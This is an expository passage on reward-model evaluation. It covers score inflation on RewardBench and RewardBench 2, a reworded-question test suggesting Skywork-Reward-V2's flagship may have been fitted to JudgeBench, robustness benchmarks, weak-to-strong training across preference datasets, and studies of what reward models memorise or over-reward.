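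The second flaw is that GPT-4 judged which response was better for some of the Chat Hard prompts. Reward models trained on GPT-4's judgments have an advantage on those pairs because they have learned to agree with it. A parallel form of RewardBench, made the same way from new prompts, would have both flaws and so could not reveal either.

### New prompts and four responses

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of the prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots, which the users had agreed to share. They checked the prompts against 20 common language model tests and found no overlap.

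| Domain | Prompts | What the reward model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Prefer an accurate response to ones with factual errors |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Prefer a response that obeys a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | Prefer a correct solution |
| Safety | 450 | Judge when a response should comply and when it should refuse |
| Focus | 495 | Prefer a response that answers the question asked |
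| Ties | 102 | Score every right answer above every wrong one, without strongly favouring one right answer |

In every domain except Ties, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. A Ties prompt, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", has several correct answers. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 160 items on precise instructions count as much as the 475 on factuality.

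Malik and colleagues report that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on RewardBench. The paper appeared at ICLR 2026, whose website lists it as *RewardEval*.

### A lower score without inflation

A drop of 20 points looks like strong evidence that the old scores were inflated, but the change of format alone could produce most of it. Suppose a reward model scores the correct response above any given incorrect one with probability 0.9. With one rival, its accuracy is 90%. If the three comparisons are independent, the probability that it beats three rivals is

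0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

or about 73%. The score falls by 17 points although the model's judgment is exactly the same.

The three comparisons are not independent, because they all involve the same correct response. If the reward model gives that response an unusually low score, the response may lose to all three incorrect ones. For example, a model that scores at random has a 25% chance of picking the right response out of four, while multiplying 0.5 three times gives only 12.5%. If a model wins each comparison 90% of the time, its accuracy with four responses could be anywhere from 70% (1 − 3 × 0.1), if losses never occurred together, to 90%, if they always did. It would be about 78% if scores for correct and incorrect responses followed normal curves with the same spread. The format can therefore lower a score of 90% by 0 to 20 points, and 12 to 17 is a reasonable guess.

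In 2025 Liu and colleagues published scores on both benchmarks for 24 earlier open reward models. The models average 89.6% on RewardBench and 65.1% on RewardBench 2, a drop of 24.4 points. The multiplication rule predicts a drop of about 18 points, which leaves 6 or 7 for other causes. The 27B Skywork model trained on version 0.2 may help explain some of that remainder.

| RewardBench | Score | Closest domain in RewardBench 2 | Score |
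|---|---|---|---|
| Chat Hard | 89.9 | Focus | 91.7 |
| Safety | 93.0 | Safety | 96.9 |
| Reasoning | 98.1 | Mathematics | 67.2 |
| No equivalent | – | Factuality | 76.7 |
| No equivalent | – | Precise instruction following | 37.5 |
| No equivalent | – | Ties | 81.8 |

On Focus and Safety, the model does slightly better on the new benchmark, even though it has to score the correct response above three others. Precise instruction following, which the old benchmark does not cover, accounts for much of the overall drop. Without it, the model's average on RewardBench 2 would be 82.9 instead of 75.3.

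The mathematics result is more suspicious. Mathematics makes up half of the Reasoning score, so a Reasoning score of 98.1 means the model got at least 96.2% of the mathematics pairs right. The multiplication rule then predicts at least 89% accuracy against three wrong solutions, but the model scored only 67.2%. The boxed answers could explain the difference. But the new problems, which run up to college-level calculus and combinatorics, may also be harder, and their wrong solutions may be more convincing. One model's scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

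### Comparing gains

A harder test lowers the scores of both old and new models, so evidence of inflation has to come from comparing how much new models improve on old ones in each test. The table uses Liu and colleagues' 2025 figures for three models that led the RewardBench leaderboard at different times, and for INF-ORM, which scored highest of the 24 models.

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
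|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 80.8 | 45.5 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.4 | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 75.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 |

From the first model to the last, the score rose by 14.3 points on RewardBench and 31.0 on RewardBench 2. A point does not mean the same thing on both tests, so the ratio of these gains, more than 200%, is not a useful measure of transfer. It is better to compare the gain on RewardBench 2 with the gain that the change of format would predict. For a rise from 80.8% to 95.1% on RewardBench, the multiplication rule predicts a rise of 33 points on RewardBench 2, and the normal curves predict 26. The actual rise of 31 points lies between the two, so there is no sign of a large shortfall over this period.

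That result is much better than Texas's or Kentucky's, but RewardBench 2 is a fairly weak audit. Many of the same researchers worked on both benchmarks, and the Focus items in RewardBench 2 are built like most of Chat Hard, with wrong responses that answer a slightly altered question. A reward model that had learned to spot such responses would score higher on both. The conversion also treats individual comparisons on the two tests as equally hard, which they probably are not.

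Comparing rankings avoids the problem of units. Across the 24 models, the correlation between the two scores is 0.87, so models that do well on one benchmark generally do well on the other. But the six highest scorers on RewardBench lie within 1.3 points of each other, and their order barely predicts their order on RewardBench 2. The model in second place, LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, has the lowest RewardBench 2 score of the six. Saturation would produce this pattern whether or not the scores were inflated.

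A few models score much lower on RewardBench 2 than expected from their RewardBench scores. The three InternLM2 models each fall short by 8 to 12 points. The largest scores almost the same as ArmoRM on RewardBench (90.2 against 90.4) but 10 points lower on RewardBench 2. However, it scores higher than ArmoRM (72.1 against 69.2) on RM-Bench, which tests whether differences in style mislead a reward model. It may therefore have a weakness that matters particularly on RewardBench 2, rather than an inflated RewardBench score. A single audit could not have distinguished between these two explanations.

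Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models and found that scores on RewardBench and RewardBench 2 agreed more closely for these than for other developers' models. They took this as a possible sign of "metric capture", meaning that other developers had fitted their models to the first RewardBench. They published both scores for 17 of their own models, and the correlation between the two is 0.97. But three of the 17 were made deliberately bad by training on reversed labels, and these extreme cases raise the correlation. Without them it is 0.90, close to the 0.87 for other developers' models. The published scores are therefore weak evidence of metric capture.

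### Changing only the training data

Models from different developers differ in size, design and training, so we cannot tell from their scores what caused a gain. Malik and colleagues came closer to a controlled experiment with three runs that used the same starting language model and settings but different preference data. One run used the Skywork data, whose makers had checked their methods on RewardBench. Another used the Tulu mix, a collection of about 270,000 pairs, and the third used both.

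| Training data | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 78.8 | 60.0 |
| Skywork | 87.1 | 65.8 |
| Both | 85.9 | 68.0 |

Compared with the Tulu run, the Skywork run gained 8.3 points on RewardBench and 5.8 on RewardBench 2, or 0.70 RewardBench 2 points for each RewardBench point. The combined run gained 7.1 and 8.0, a ratio of 1.13. The Skywork gain therefore carried over to RewardBench 2 at about 60% of the combined run's rate. A developer choosing between the two would have picked the Skywork data alone based on RewardBench, but the combination based on RewardBench 2.

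The 2.2-point advantage of the combined data could easily be due to chance. Three of RewardBench 2's domains have fewer than 200 items, so the standard error of a score near 65% is about 1.3 points.

The results for separate domains are more convincing because they recur across all five models tested. Malik and colleagues compared the two data sets on five small language models, reporting the best run for each combination. All five reward models scored higher with Skywork data than with Tulu data on Focus, by 7 to 22 points, and on Safety, by 5 to 9, but lower on Factuality, by 8 to 13.

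RewardBench has sections that resemble Focus and Safety but none for factual accuracy, so its score would not show the loss of factual judgment. The gains on Focus and Safety are real, since they appear on new prompts, but anyone who read the score as a measure of general ability would overestimate the improvement. This pattern resembles the reallocation that Koretz and Béguin described in schools.

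Part of the Factuality difference may come from the audit itself. GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, labeled the Tulu mix. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude also decided which responses in the Factuality domain were accurate, and the researchers dropped items on which the two disagreed. Reward models trained on Tulu data may thus have had the same kind of advantage on RewardBench 2 that Wang and colleagues described in Chat Hard.

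### RewardBench 2 as a target

RewardBench 2 was a low-stakes test only for models finished before June 2025. Since then, developers have reported scores on it as they did on the first version. When Liu and colleagues introduced Skywork-Reward-V2 in July 2025, their best model scored 86.5, ten points above any of the 24 earlier models. By mid-2026, Wizwand's *reward modeling* page, which collects published results, listed a top score of 92.1. The highest score it listed for the original RewardBench was still 97.8.

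Scores reported as RewardBench 2 do not always come from the same test. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the Ties domain, which does not suit its method, and uses 500 of the remaining 1,763 items to develop its evaluation instructions, leaving 1,263 for testing. Dropping Ties can change a score considerably. The smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model scores 61.3 on all six domains and would score 66.7 without Ties. Using benchmark items for development also makes the benchmark less independent, and so less useful as an audit, even though the 500 items do not count towards the final score.

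*Skill-RM* (2026) compares systems on RewardBench 2 and two other benchmarks but omits the original RewardBench. The strongest conventional reward model it compares is an 8B model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which scores 84.1 on RewardBench 2. The model's developers knew about RewardBench 2 before they released the model, so checking that score requires another test.

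## Skywork-Reward-V2 and the reworded JudgeBench questions

Skywork-Reward-V2 is a series of eight reward models that Liu and colleagues released in July 2025. None has more than 8 billion parameters, but the flagship, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M, beat every earlier open reward model on all seven benchmarks in the team's comparison. The same month, the researcher Zhilin Wang removed an irrelevant instruction from some questions in JudgeBench, one of the seven benchmarks, and the flagship's accuracy on those questions fell by almost 14 percentage points.

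### The training data

The table compares the flagship with the model most closely related to it, called the 26M model here, and with INF-ORM, which had the highest average of the 24 earlier open models.

| | INF-ORM (70B) | 26M model (8B) | Flagship (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 95.1 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| RewardBench 2 | 76.5 | 84.1 | 86.5 |
| RM-Bench | 75.4 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| JudgeBench | 70.2 | 80.0 | 83.4 |
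| Average of all seven | 73.8 | 85.8 | 88.6 |

The new models have the standard design and training objective, so the team credits its data for their results. It gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and cleaned them in two stages. In the first, people checked labels with the help of search engines and language models, and language models then labelled similar pairs using the human-checked ones as examples. After each round of labelling, the team trained a reward model, found the pairs it got wrong, and added more pairs like them. The first stage produced about a million pairs.

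The second stage was automatic. The team trained a "gold" reward model only on human-checked labels, then kept a pair if the original label agreed with the gold model and with either the best first-stage reward model or the language-model judges.

The two stages left 26 million pairs, which the team used to train seven of the eight models. For the flagship, which the team calls an experimental release, it added pairs from the 14 million it had discarded. It first swapped the chosen and rejected responses in these pairs, reasoning that many discarded pairs had been labeled the wrong way round. The team did not release the data with the models.

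### JudgeBench and the repeated letter

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* to test whether a judge can tell a correct response from an incorrect one on hard questions. They had GPT-4o answer each question several times, kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right response with a wrong one for each. Because one model wrote both responses, differences in style give a judge little help.

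JudgeBench has 350 pairs, of which 154 are in its Knowledge category. The Knowledge pairs come from MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. The five reward models that Tan and colleagues tested scored between 59% and 64% on the whole benchmark.

The Knowledge prompts also include an instruction to write the letter of the answer five times in a row. A response that argues for option C, for example, ends with "CCCCC". Wang thinks this was meant to help a program extract the answers. MMLU-Pro's own instructions don't include it. The repeated letters don't help anyone decide which response is right, since each response already states its answer.

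Wang was suspicious of the flagship before testing it. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Wang writes that large gains on all seven benchmarks at once are implausible, partly because scores on some of them are barely related. JudgeBench was the most surprising case because the flagship scored 79.9% on its Knowledge questions, against 67.5% for o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, at its highest setting. A reasoning model may write thousands of words before deciding, while the flagship reads each response once and gives a number.

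### Wang's test

Wang deleted the instruction from all 154 Knowledge prompts and the repeated letters from the responses, then scored five Skywork models of similar size on both versions.

| Model | Original | Reworded | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| 26M model | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| Same 26 million pairs, Qwen3 8B base | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| First series, version 0.1 | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
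| First series, version 0.2 | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

Deleting the letters may make the final answer harder for any reward model to find. The other four models show how large that effect is, much as students in other districts did for the new question formats in the 1991 study.

The training data for the two first-series models dates from September 2024, a month before JudgeBench appeared, so they are unlikely to have learned its particular format. They still lost more than 5 points, so a drop of that size is not a sign of inflation. The 26M model is the closest match to the flagship, with the same base model, training method and 26 million pairs. The flagship's drop was 9 points larger, and the known difference between the two is the flagship's additional flipped pairs.

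The reworded questions also give a rough measure of how much of a model's improvement transfers to new wording. From version 0.2 to the 26M model, accuracy rose by 15.0 points on the original questions and 16.2 on the reworded ones, so the whole gain transferred. From version 0.2 to the flagship, it rose by 20.8 points on the original questions and 13.0 on the reworded ones, so most of the gain (about 63%) transferred, even if the flagship's score is inflated.

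### How uncertain the difference is

Each of the 154 questions is worth 0.65 points. The flagship lost a net 21 questions and the 26M model lost a net 7, so the 9-point difference comes from 14 questions.

The uncertainty depends on how many answers changed in each direction, which Wang did not report. Let a be the number of questions that a model got right before the rewording and wrong after it, b the number that changed the other way, and n the total. The drop is (a − b)/n, and its standard error is

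√{[(a + b)/n − ((a − b)/n)²] / n}

If no answer changed from wrong to right, a is 21 for the flagship and 7 for the 26M model. The standard errors of the two drops are then 2.8 and 1.7 points, and the standard error of the difference between them is √(2.8² + 1.7²), or about 3.2 points. If ten answers changed from wrong to right for each model, a must be 31 and 17 to give the same net losses, and the standard error of the difference rises to about 5.2 points.

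| | Standard error | 95% interval for the extra drop |
|---|---|---|
| No answers improved | 3.2 points | 3 to 15 points |
| Ten improved for each model | 5.2 points | −1 to 19 points |

These calculations treat the two models' changes as independent. If both models tended to change on the same questions, the uncertainty would be smaller. Comparing the flagship with the average of all four other models would not reduce the uncertainty much, because most of it comes from the flagship's own results.

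The result is suggestive but not conclusive. Wang singled out the flagship in advance, which strengthens the evidence. If Wang had instead picked the model with the largest of the five drops afterward, that drop would look unusual more often by chance. But Wang also chose which feature of the questions to remove, and reported only this one test.

Liu and colleagues weight JudgeBench's four categories equally, so taking 9 points off Knowledge would lower the flagship's overall score only modestly, from 83.4 to about 81.1. That is still slightly above the 26M model's score.

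### Explanations for the larger drop

Contamination is one possibility. By October 2024, nearly all of the seven benchmarks had been published with their answers, RewardBench 2 being an exception. Liu and colleagues removed any training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. Wang points out that such a filter misses paraphrases and can miss multiple-choice questions whose options are reordered or labeled "a." instead of "A)".

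However, the sentence about repeating the letter has 15 words, so the filter should have caught any training prompt that contained it word for word. The team judged about 23% of the pairs flagged in the first round to be false alarms. If those pairs went back into the training data, some could have shared only this instruction with JudgeBench. A model could then have learned the format without being trained on the questions.

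In a later version of the paper, the team describes a stricter check that found no contamination. They searched prompts and responses for shared runs of 5 to 13 words, then used a large language model to separate real matches from common phrases.

The flagship's data could also favour the benchmarks without containing any of their items. Wang suspects the team of choosing pairs that raise benchmark scores, and cites the overlap between RewardBench and version 0.1 of the first series' data as a sign that it knew how to do this. The paper does report average benchmark scores throughout the cleaning process. In an early version of the data, adding flipped pairs raised the average from 79.0 to 83.0 after the last round of the first stage. Liu and colleagues say their evidence for using these pairs is purely empirical and they had no budget to examine them thoroughly. In a sample they checked,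 people agreed with 92% of the flips. The new labels are therefore mostly right, but training on correct labels can still give a model habits that help mainly on benchmarks.

Wang's third hypothesis is that the Llama base model interacts with the preference data. Wang compares Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B "trained on the exact same preference data" and gives gaps of 13.4 points on RM-Bench and 10 on JudgeBench. But those gaps are for the flagship, which was trained on extra data. The gaps between the two models trained on the same data are 10.2 and 6.6 points. The base model alone can't explain Wang's test result, because the flagship and the 26M model have the same base model. It could still matter in combination with the flipped pairs.

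Finally, the flagship may rely more on a clear final answer. A string like "CCCCC" makes it easy to tell which option a response chose, and a model that depends on it will do worse when it is missing. This could happen without any leaked questions. The score would still be inflated as a measure of general judgment, since most responses that a reward model scores in practice do not end this way.

High scores would also fall the most if rewording turned some answers into guesses, because accuracy would move towards 50%. The flagship lost 45% of its advantage over guessing and version 0.2 lost 60%, so the flagship's drop is not extreme by this measure. But the 26M model lost only 19%. At that rate the flagship would have dropped by about 6 points, so its higher starting score does not explain why it dropped more than the 26M model.

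### Wang's position and Skywork's later paper

Wang has a professional interest in the question as lead author of the Nvidia research behind Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B, a competing reward model that the flagship beat on every benchmark. Nvidia also publishes preference data, and Wang argues in the post that current benchmarks disadvantage developers who do. None of this affects the arithmetic, and anyone can repeat the test because the models and JudgeBench are public. Wang claims only that the flagship "possibly (but not definitively)" gamed the benchmarks.

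Skywork does not appear to have replied directly, and no one seems to have published a repeat of the test. One of Wang's complaints was that the team had not tried using the models to train a policy, and the later version of the paper adds such experiments. It also adds a comparison with human judgments on an unpublished set of pairs, where the 26M model agreed with people 81.2% of the time and GPT-4o 74.3%. Neither addition includes the flagship. The abstract of the ICLR 2026 version, *Human-AI Curation Synergy*, also describes only models trained on the 26 million pairs.

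*One Bias After Another* (2026), a study of reward model biases, also includes the 26M model and describes it as the leader on RewardBench 2, although the flagship's published score is higher.

### Rewording RewardBench

Wang changed one feature of one set of questions. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) had already tried 28 changes on RewardBench's response pairs, each meant to preserve which response was better. Some changes put quotation marks around the text or spaces around punctuation. Others imitated ordinary noise, such as typos, paraphrases, or errors from turning text into speech and back. A third group targeted particular subjects, for example by adding the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs in a coding pair.

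In tests of ten leading reward models, accuracy dropped substantially across model types and sizes. Some changes to the pairs pushed it below 50%. Among the seven conventional reward models, the most accurate on the original pairs lost first place after 18 of the 28 changes. But the leading models had similar original scores, so modest drops could reorder them.

To test the boxed-answer flaw in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, Wu and colleagues put the wrong answers in boxes instead of the right ones. One reward model's accuracy fell from over 95% to 73%. If its scores had depended only on the boxes, its accuracy would have fallen close to zero, so they also depended on the mathematics.

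The 22-point drop probably overstates the inflation, because after the swap the box points to the wrong answer. If the box then lowers accuracy as much as it raised it before, accuracy without the clue would be about 84%, and the inflation about 11 points. Mathematics makes up an eighth of the RewardBench score, so this inflation would add only about 1.4 points to the total. Wang's method avoids the overstatement by removing the feature from both responses instead of reversing it.

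Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward model on a general set of conversations. The table shows how many percentage points it lost on reworded pairs.

| Section | All changes | Paraphrase only |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15.3 | 5.0 |
| Chat Hard | 16.6 | 6.6 |
| Safety | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| Reasoning | 20.7 | 4.9 |

This model was built for the experiment, not to compete on the leaderboard, yet it also lost a lot of accuracy. Large drops can therefore come from ordinary brittleness, and they are evidence of inflation only if they are larger than the drops in comparable models not fitted to the benchmark.

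The researchers then tried to make the model less brittle. For a prompt x, a response y with rating s and a paraphrase ỹ of that response, they trained it to minimise

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

The first term penalises scores that differ from the rating. The second penalises differences between the scores for the response and its paraphrase, and α sets the weight of this second term. On Chat, the new model scored lower than the standard one on the original pairs (90.5% against 93.6%) but higher on the reworded ones (82.6% against 78.3%). It was also more robust to changes other than paraphrasing, so it had learned more than how to handle paraphrases.

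Reworded questions can become targets too. Three months after reWordBench appeared, *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) used it to compare a new training method with older ones. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that a fixed set of altered questions may eventually enter training data. Rewording also does not remove all inflation, because a model that had memorised the answer to a JudgeBench question could still use it after Wang removed the repeated letters.

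### Measuring changes in confidence

*Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the better response instead of accuracy. If typos lower that probability from 0.90 to 0.60, accuracy stays the same, but the method records a loss of 0.30.

They calculate this loss for every pair and divide the average by the standard deviation to get an effect size. Multiplying the effect size by the square root of the number of pairs gives a test statistic. If the average loss were 0.05 and the standard deviation 0.20, the effect size would be 0.25. With 154 pairs, the statistic would be 0.25 × √154, or about 3.1, which would rarely happen by chance.

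Zang and colleagues use a permutation test to estimate how often chance alone would produce an average loss this large. If a change to the text has no systematic effect, a loss is as likely as a gain of the same size. The test therefore flips the signs of the recorded losses at random many times and counts how often the average is as large as the real one. Because they apply ten kinds of change, they also correct for the number of tests. Without a correction, ten independent tests at the 5% level would have a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

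This method would get more information from Wang's 154 questions than counting right and wrong answers does. It would still need the related models for comparison, since a significant loss of confidence shows only that a reward model is sensitive to the change.

### Separating style from correctness

Length and formatting can also mislead reward models. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024; a different Liu from Skywork's) includes every right and wrong response in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Each of the 1,327 items allows nine comparisons. In the three "easy" comparisons the right response has the more elaborate style, in the three "normal" ones the styles match, and in the three "hard" ones the wrong response is more elaborate.

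The reward model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 shows how strong the effect can be. On chat questions, it always scored a detailed, formatted right answer above a short wrong one. When the right answer was short and the wrong one was detailed and formatted, it scored the right one higher only 2% of the time. Its average accuracy was about 93% on easy comparisons, 72% on normal ones and 19% on hard ones. A benchmark whose better responses also tend to be longer would make this model look far more accurate than it is when styles match.

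| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B, version 0.2 | 88.9 | 71.9 | 42.1 |
| INF-ORM | 92.1 | 80.0 | 54.0 |
| 26M model | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |
| Flagship | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 |

The weakness of the first Skywork series seems to come largely from its data. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) trained a different base model, a third of the size, on the same version 0.2 pairs and got almost the same results (87.6, 70.6 and 42.4).

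The flagship has the smallest gap between easy and hard comparisons on RM-Bench, at 4 points. If that result is sound, the flagship is much less easily misled by style than earlier models, whatever caused its drop on JudgeBench. But RM-Bench had been public for nine months when the flagship came out, and the flagship's score on it is one of those that made Wang suspicious. Applying the same three styles to new questions would check the result independently.

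## Reward models tested on preference data from another source

Testing a reward model on preference data from another source is a harder check than rewording a benchmark's questions. The task stays the same, such as choosing the more helpful response, but the prompts, responses and labels come from another data set. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran this check with six sets of preference pairs in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*.

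Three of the datasets (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) concern helpfulness, and the other three (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL) concern harmlessness. Anthropic Helpful consists of short chatbot answers that people compared in pairs. The preferred answers in HelpSteer3 are about seven times as long, and several annotators graded them. GPT-4 rated the responses in UltraFeedback.

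The study is about weak-to-strong training, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. Researchers use it to imitate a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than they are. Le and colleagues trained a small "teacher" reward model on half of a data set, using the set's own labels. The teacher then labelled the other half, and a larger "student" learned from those labels alone. The team used Llama models with 1B and 8B parameters and Qwen models with 1.7B and 8B. They tested each teacher and student on unseen pairs from the same data set and on the other two sets in its category.

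### Students and their teachers

The table shows how many percentage points more than its teacher each Llama student scored.

| Training data | Same data set | Other data sets |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 1.7 | 1.5 (Anthropic Helpful), 4.8 (UltraFeedback) |
| Anthropic Helpful | 3.1 | 4.6 (HelpSteer3), 5.0 (UltraFeedback) |
| UltraFeedback | 1.7 | 5.8 (HelpSteer3), 0.6 (Anthropic Helpful) |
| Anthropic Harmless | 3.1 | 2.0 (PKU-SafeRLHF), 0.0 (RAIL) |
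| PKU-SafeRLHF | 4.9 | 2.7 (Anthropic Harmless), 2.3 (RAIL) |
| RAIL | 1.0 | 2.4 (Anthropic Harmless), 2.0 (PKU-SafeRLHF) |

Some gains shrank or disappeared on preference data from another source. The student trained on Anthropic Harmless beat its teacher by 3.1 points on that dataset but only matched it on RAIL. For the student trained on UltraFeedback, a gain of 1.7 points shrank to 0.6 on Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues conclude that good results on the training source can hide failure on other data.

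Across both model families, though, students beat their teachers in 22 of 24 tests on other data sets. The average gain was 2.4 points on those sets and 1.2 on the training source, where three of the six Qwen students did worse than their teachers. The student differs from the teacher mainly in size, and a larger model's better grasp of language should help with any data. Even the zero gain on RAIL is uncertain, because with 973 test pairs the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points if the two models' errors are independent. A real gain of nearly 3 points could have been missed.

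Weak-to-strong training can fail more badly when the teacher has to label unfamiliar data, which Le and colleagues' teachers did not have to do. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025), a teacher trained on clean photographs labeled corrupted ones. The student did worse than the teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption.

### The advantage of the home data set

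The source of the training data matters much more when the reward models are the same size. Le and colleagues also trained 8B models directly on each data set's own labels. These are the accuracies of the Llama versions.

| Tested on | Trained on HelpSteer3 | Trained on Anthropic Helpful | Trained on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 67.8 | 71.3 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 61.0 | 72.6 | 64.7 |
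| UltraFeedback | 73.5 | 71.5 | 77.3 |

Suppose a developer has to choose between the first two models. The first is ahead by about 12 points on HelpSteer3, and the second is ahead by about 12 on Anthropic Helpful. On UltraFeedback, which neither model trained on, the first is ahead by only 2. The results are more extreme for the Qwen versions, where the model trained on HelpSteer3 leads by 14 points on HelpSteer3 but trails by 3 on UltraFeedback.

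*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) reports a similar comparison between a model trained on Skywork data (version 0.2) and one trained on Anthropic's helpful and harmless pairs combined. On unseen Skywork pairs, the Skywork model scored 92.6% and the Anthropic-data model 74.0%. On UltraFeedback, which neither was trained on, they scored 71.7% and 71.1%. The Skywork model's lead was therefore 18.6 points on its own test but only 0.6 on UltraFeedback. Points on the two tests are not equivalent, but that matters little when one of the leads is close to zero.

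Le and colleagues measured how far each student fell short of a model trained on the target data set's own labels, then split the shortfall in two. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, the calculation is

72.6 − 54.4 = (72.6 − 61.0) + (61.0 − 54.4) = 11.6 + 6.6

The student scored 54.4%. Training on HelpSteer3's own labels instead of the teacher's would have raised that to 61.0%, and training on Anthropic Helpful to 72.6%. On average, the shortfall on other data sets was 6.4 points, of which 5.2 came from the change of data set and 1.2 from the teacher's labels. Most of the shortfall would therefore affect ordinary reward models too. The 5.2 points are an average of 8.4 for the helpfulness sets and 2.0 for the harmlessness sets.

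### Drift in internal representations

Le and colleagues suggest that training on one source changes the model's internal representations, the lists of numbers it computes for each piece of text. They argue that before this training, the representations contain information useful for judging many kinds of response, and that training on one data set shifts them towards features that matter mostly in that set.

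To test this, they kept a frozen copy of the original 8B model and penalised the student for moving away from it:

total penalty = preference penalty + λ × average squared difference between the two models' representations

They call this method ANCHOR, and λ sets how strongly it restrains the student. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, ANCHOR increased the gain over the teacher on Anthropic Helpful from 1.5 to 8.2 points. The anchored student's representations generally stayed closer to the original's. However, the student that stayed closest did not perform best, because a large λ kept it from learning the task.

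The averages give less support to the drift explanation. ANCHOR raised accuracy by about 0.9 points on other data sets and 1.1 on the training source, so it improved the students without narrowing the gap between the two. One Qwen student still scored 2.6 points below its teacher on Anthropic Helpful. Le and colleagues acknowledge that drift may not be the only cause, since the prompts, writing and labelling rules all change together from one data set to another.

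### What reward models memorise

A study of memorisation gives a more concrete account of what a reward model can pick up from one source. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, used a measure called counterfactual memorisation, which compares reward models that trained on a particular pair with models that did not:

memorisation = average P(chosen) with the pair in training − average P(chosen) with the pair left out

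Here P(chosen) is the probability that the Bradley-Terry formula gives to the chosen response. If it averages 0.90 across models trained with the pair and 0.55 across models trained without it, memorisation is 0.35. A pair that averages 0.90 in both cases scores zero, because the preference could be predicted from other pairs. But a pair that averages 0.30 in both cases also scores zero, so Verhoeven and colleagues also examined the two averages separately.

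The researchers trained the same 1B Llama model on 25 subsets of each of two data sets, PRISM and Community Alignment. Each pair was in 20 subsets and left out of five, and each subset contained either all of a person's pairs or none of them. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) reports that 1,500 people from many countries rated the responses in PRISM, often on topics where people disagree. The researchers then trained a small neural network to predict memorisation from features of the responses and the people, and calculated how much each feature contributed.

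In PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each response. Twenty-one models wrote the opening responses, and the reward models learned to favour responses from the models people usually liked. When someone chose a less popular model's response, the reward models tended to get the pair wrong unless they had trained on it.

This could give a reward model an advantage on data from the source it was trained on. Unseen PRISM pairs come from the same 21 models, so recognising which model wrote a response helps with them too. It would help much less on a data set with responses from different models. *One Bias After Another* found a weaker sensitivity of this kind in five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series. Their scores correlated with how closely a response matched a particular language model's style. The correlations averaged about 0.1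 in absolute value, though some reached 0.2 to 0.4.

One model wrote every response in Community Alignment, so the reward models could not use the writer's identity as a cue. Instead, they memorised the choices of people with at most a secondary education. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, and Verhoeven and colleagues found that their English and topics did not differ from those of other participants. The researchers therefore treat the effect as an artifact of how the data set was built. But these people may have preferred different answers, in which case the reward models had learned their real preferences.

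The reward models also memorised pairs in which people strongly preferred one response. Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misuse of memory, which would be better used for pairs with only a slight preference and for exceptions. But in PRISM, the training objective pushed the models towards larger score differences on pairs with a strong preference.

The reward models relied too much on simple cues when scoring pairs they had not seen. They favoured longer and more complex responses, and responses that complied with a request over ones that refused. They had to memorise the pairs where the preferred response went against these cues. In the most heavily memorised PRISM pairs, the chosen response was often brief, sometimes a single word.

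Memorisation was probably higher than in normal practice because Verhoeven and colleagues made three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs was best after one pass and then fell by two or three points. A smaller experiment with a 3B model gave similar results. The features explained only 39% of the variation in memorisation in PRISM and about a third in Community Alignment, and the analysis does not show that they caused it.

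### Length, flattery and other cues

A cue can be a fair guide to quality, so a reward model that uses it isn't necessarily wrong. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore compared reward models' judgments with people's. They had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. A second rewrite removed the exaggeration, so both versions had been through the same process. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

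Four reward models trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork data disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon, but on only about 15% for list formatting, which people also liked. Across the five features, the correlation between a feature's strength and preference averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

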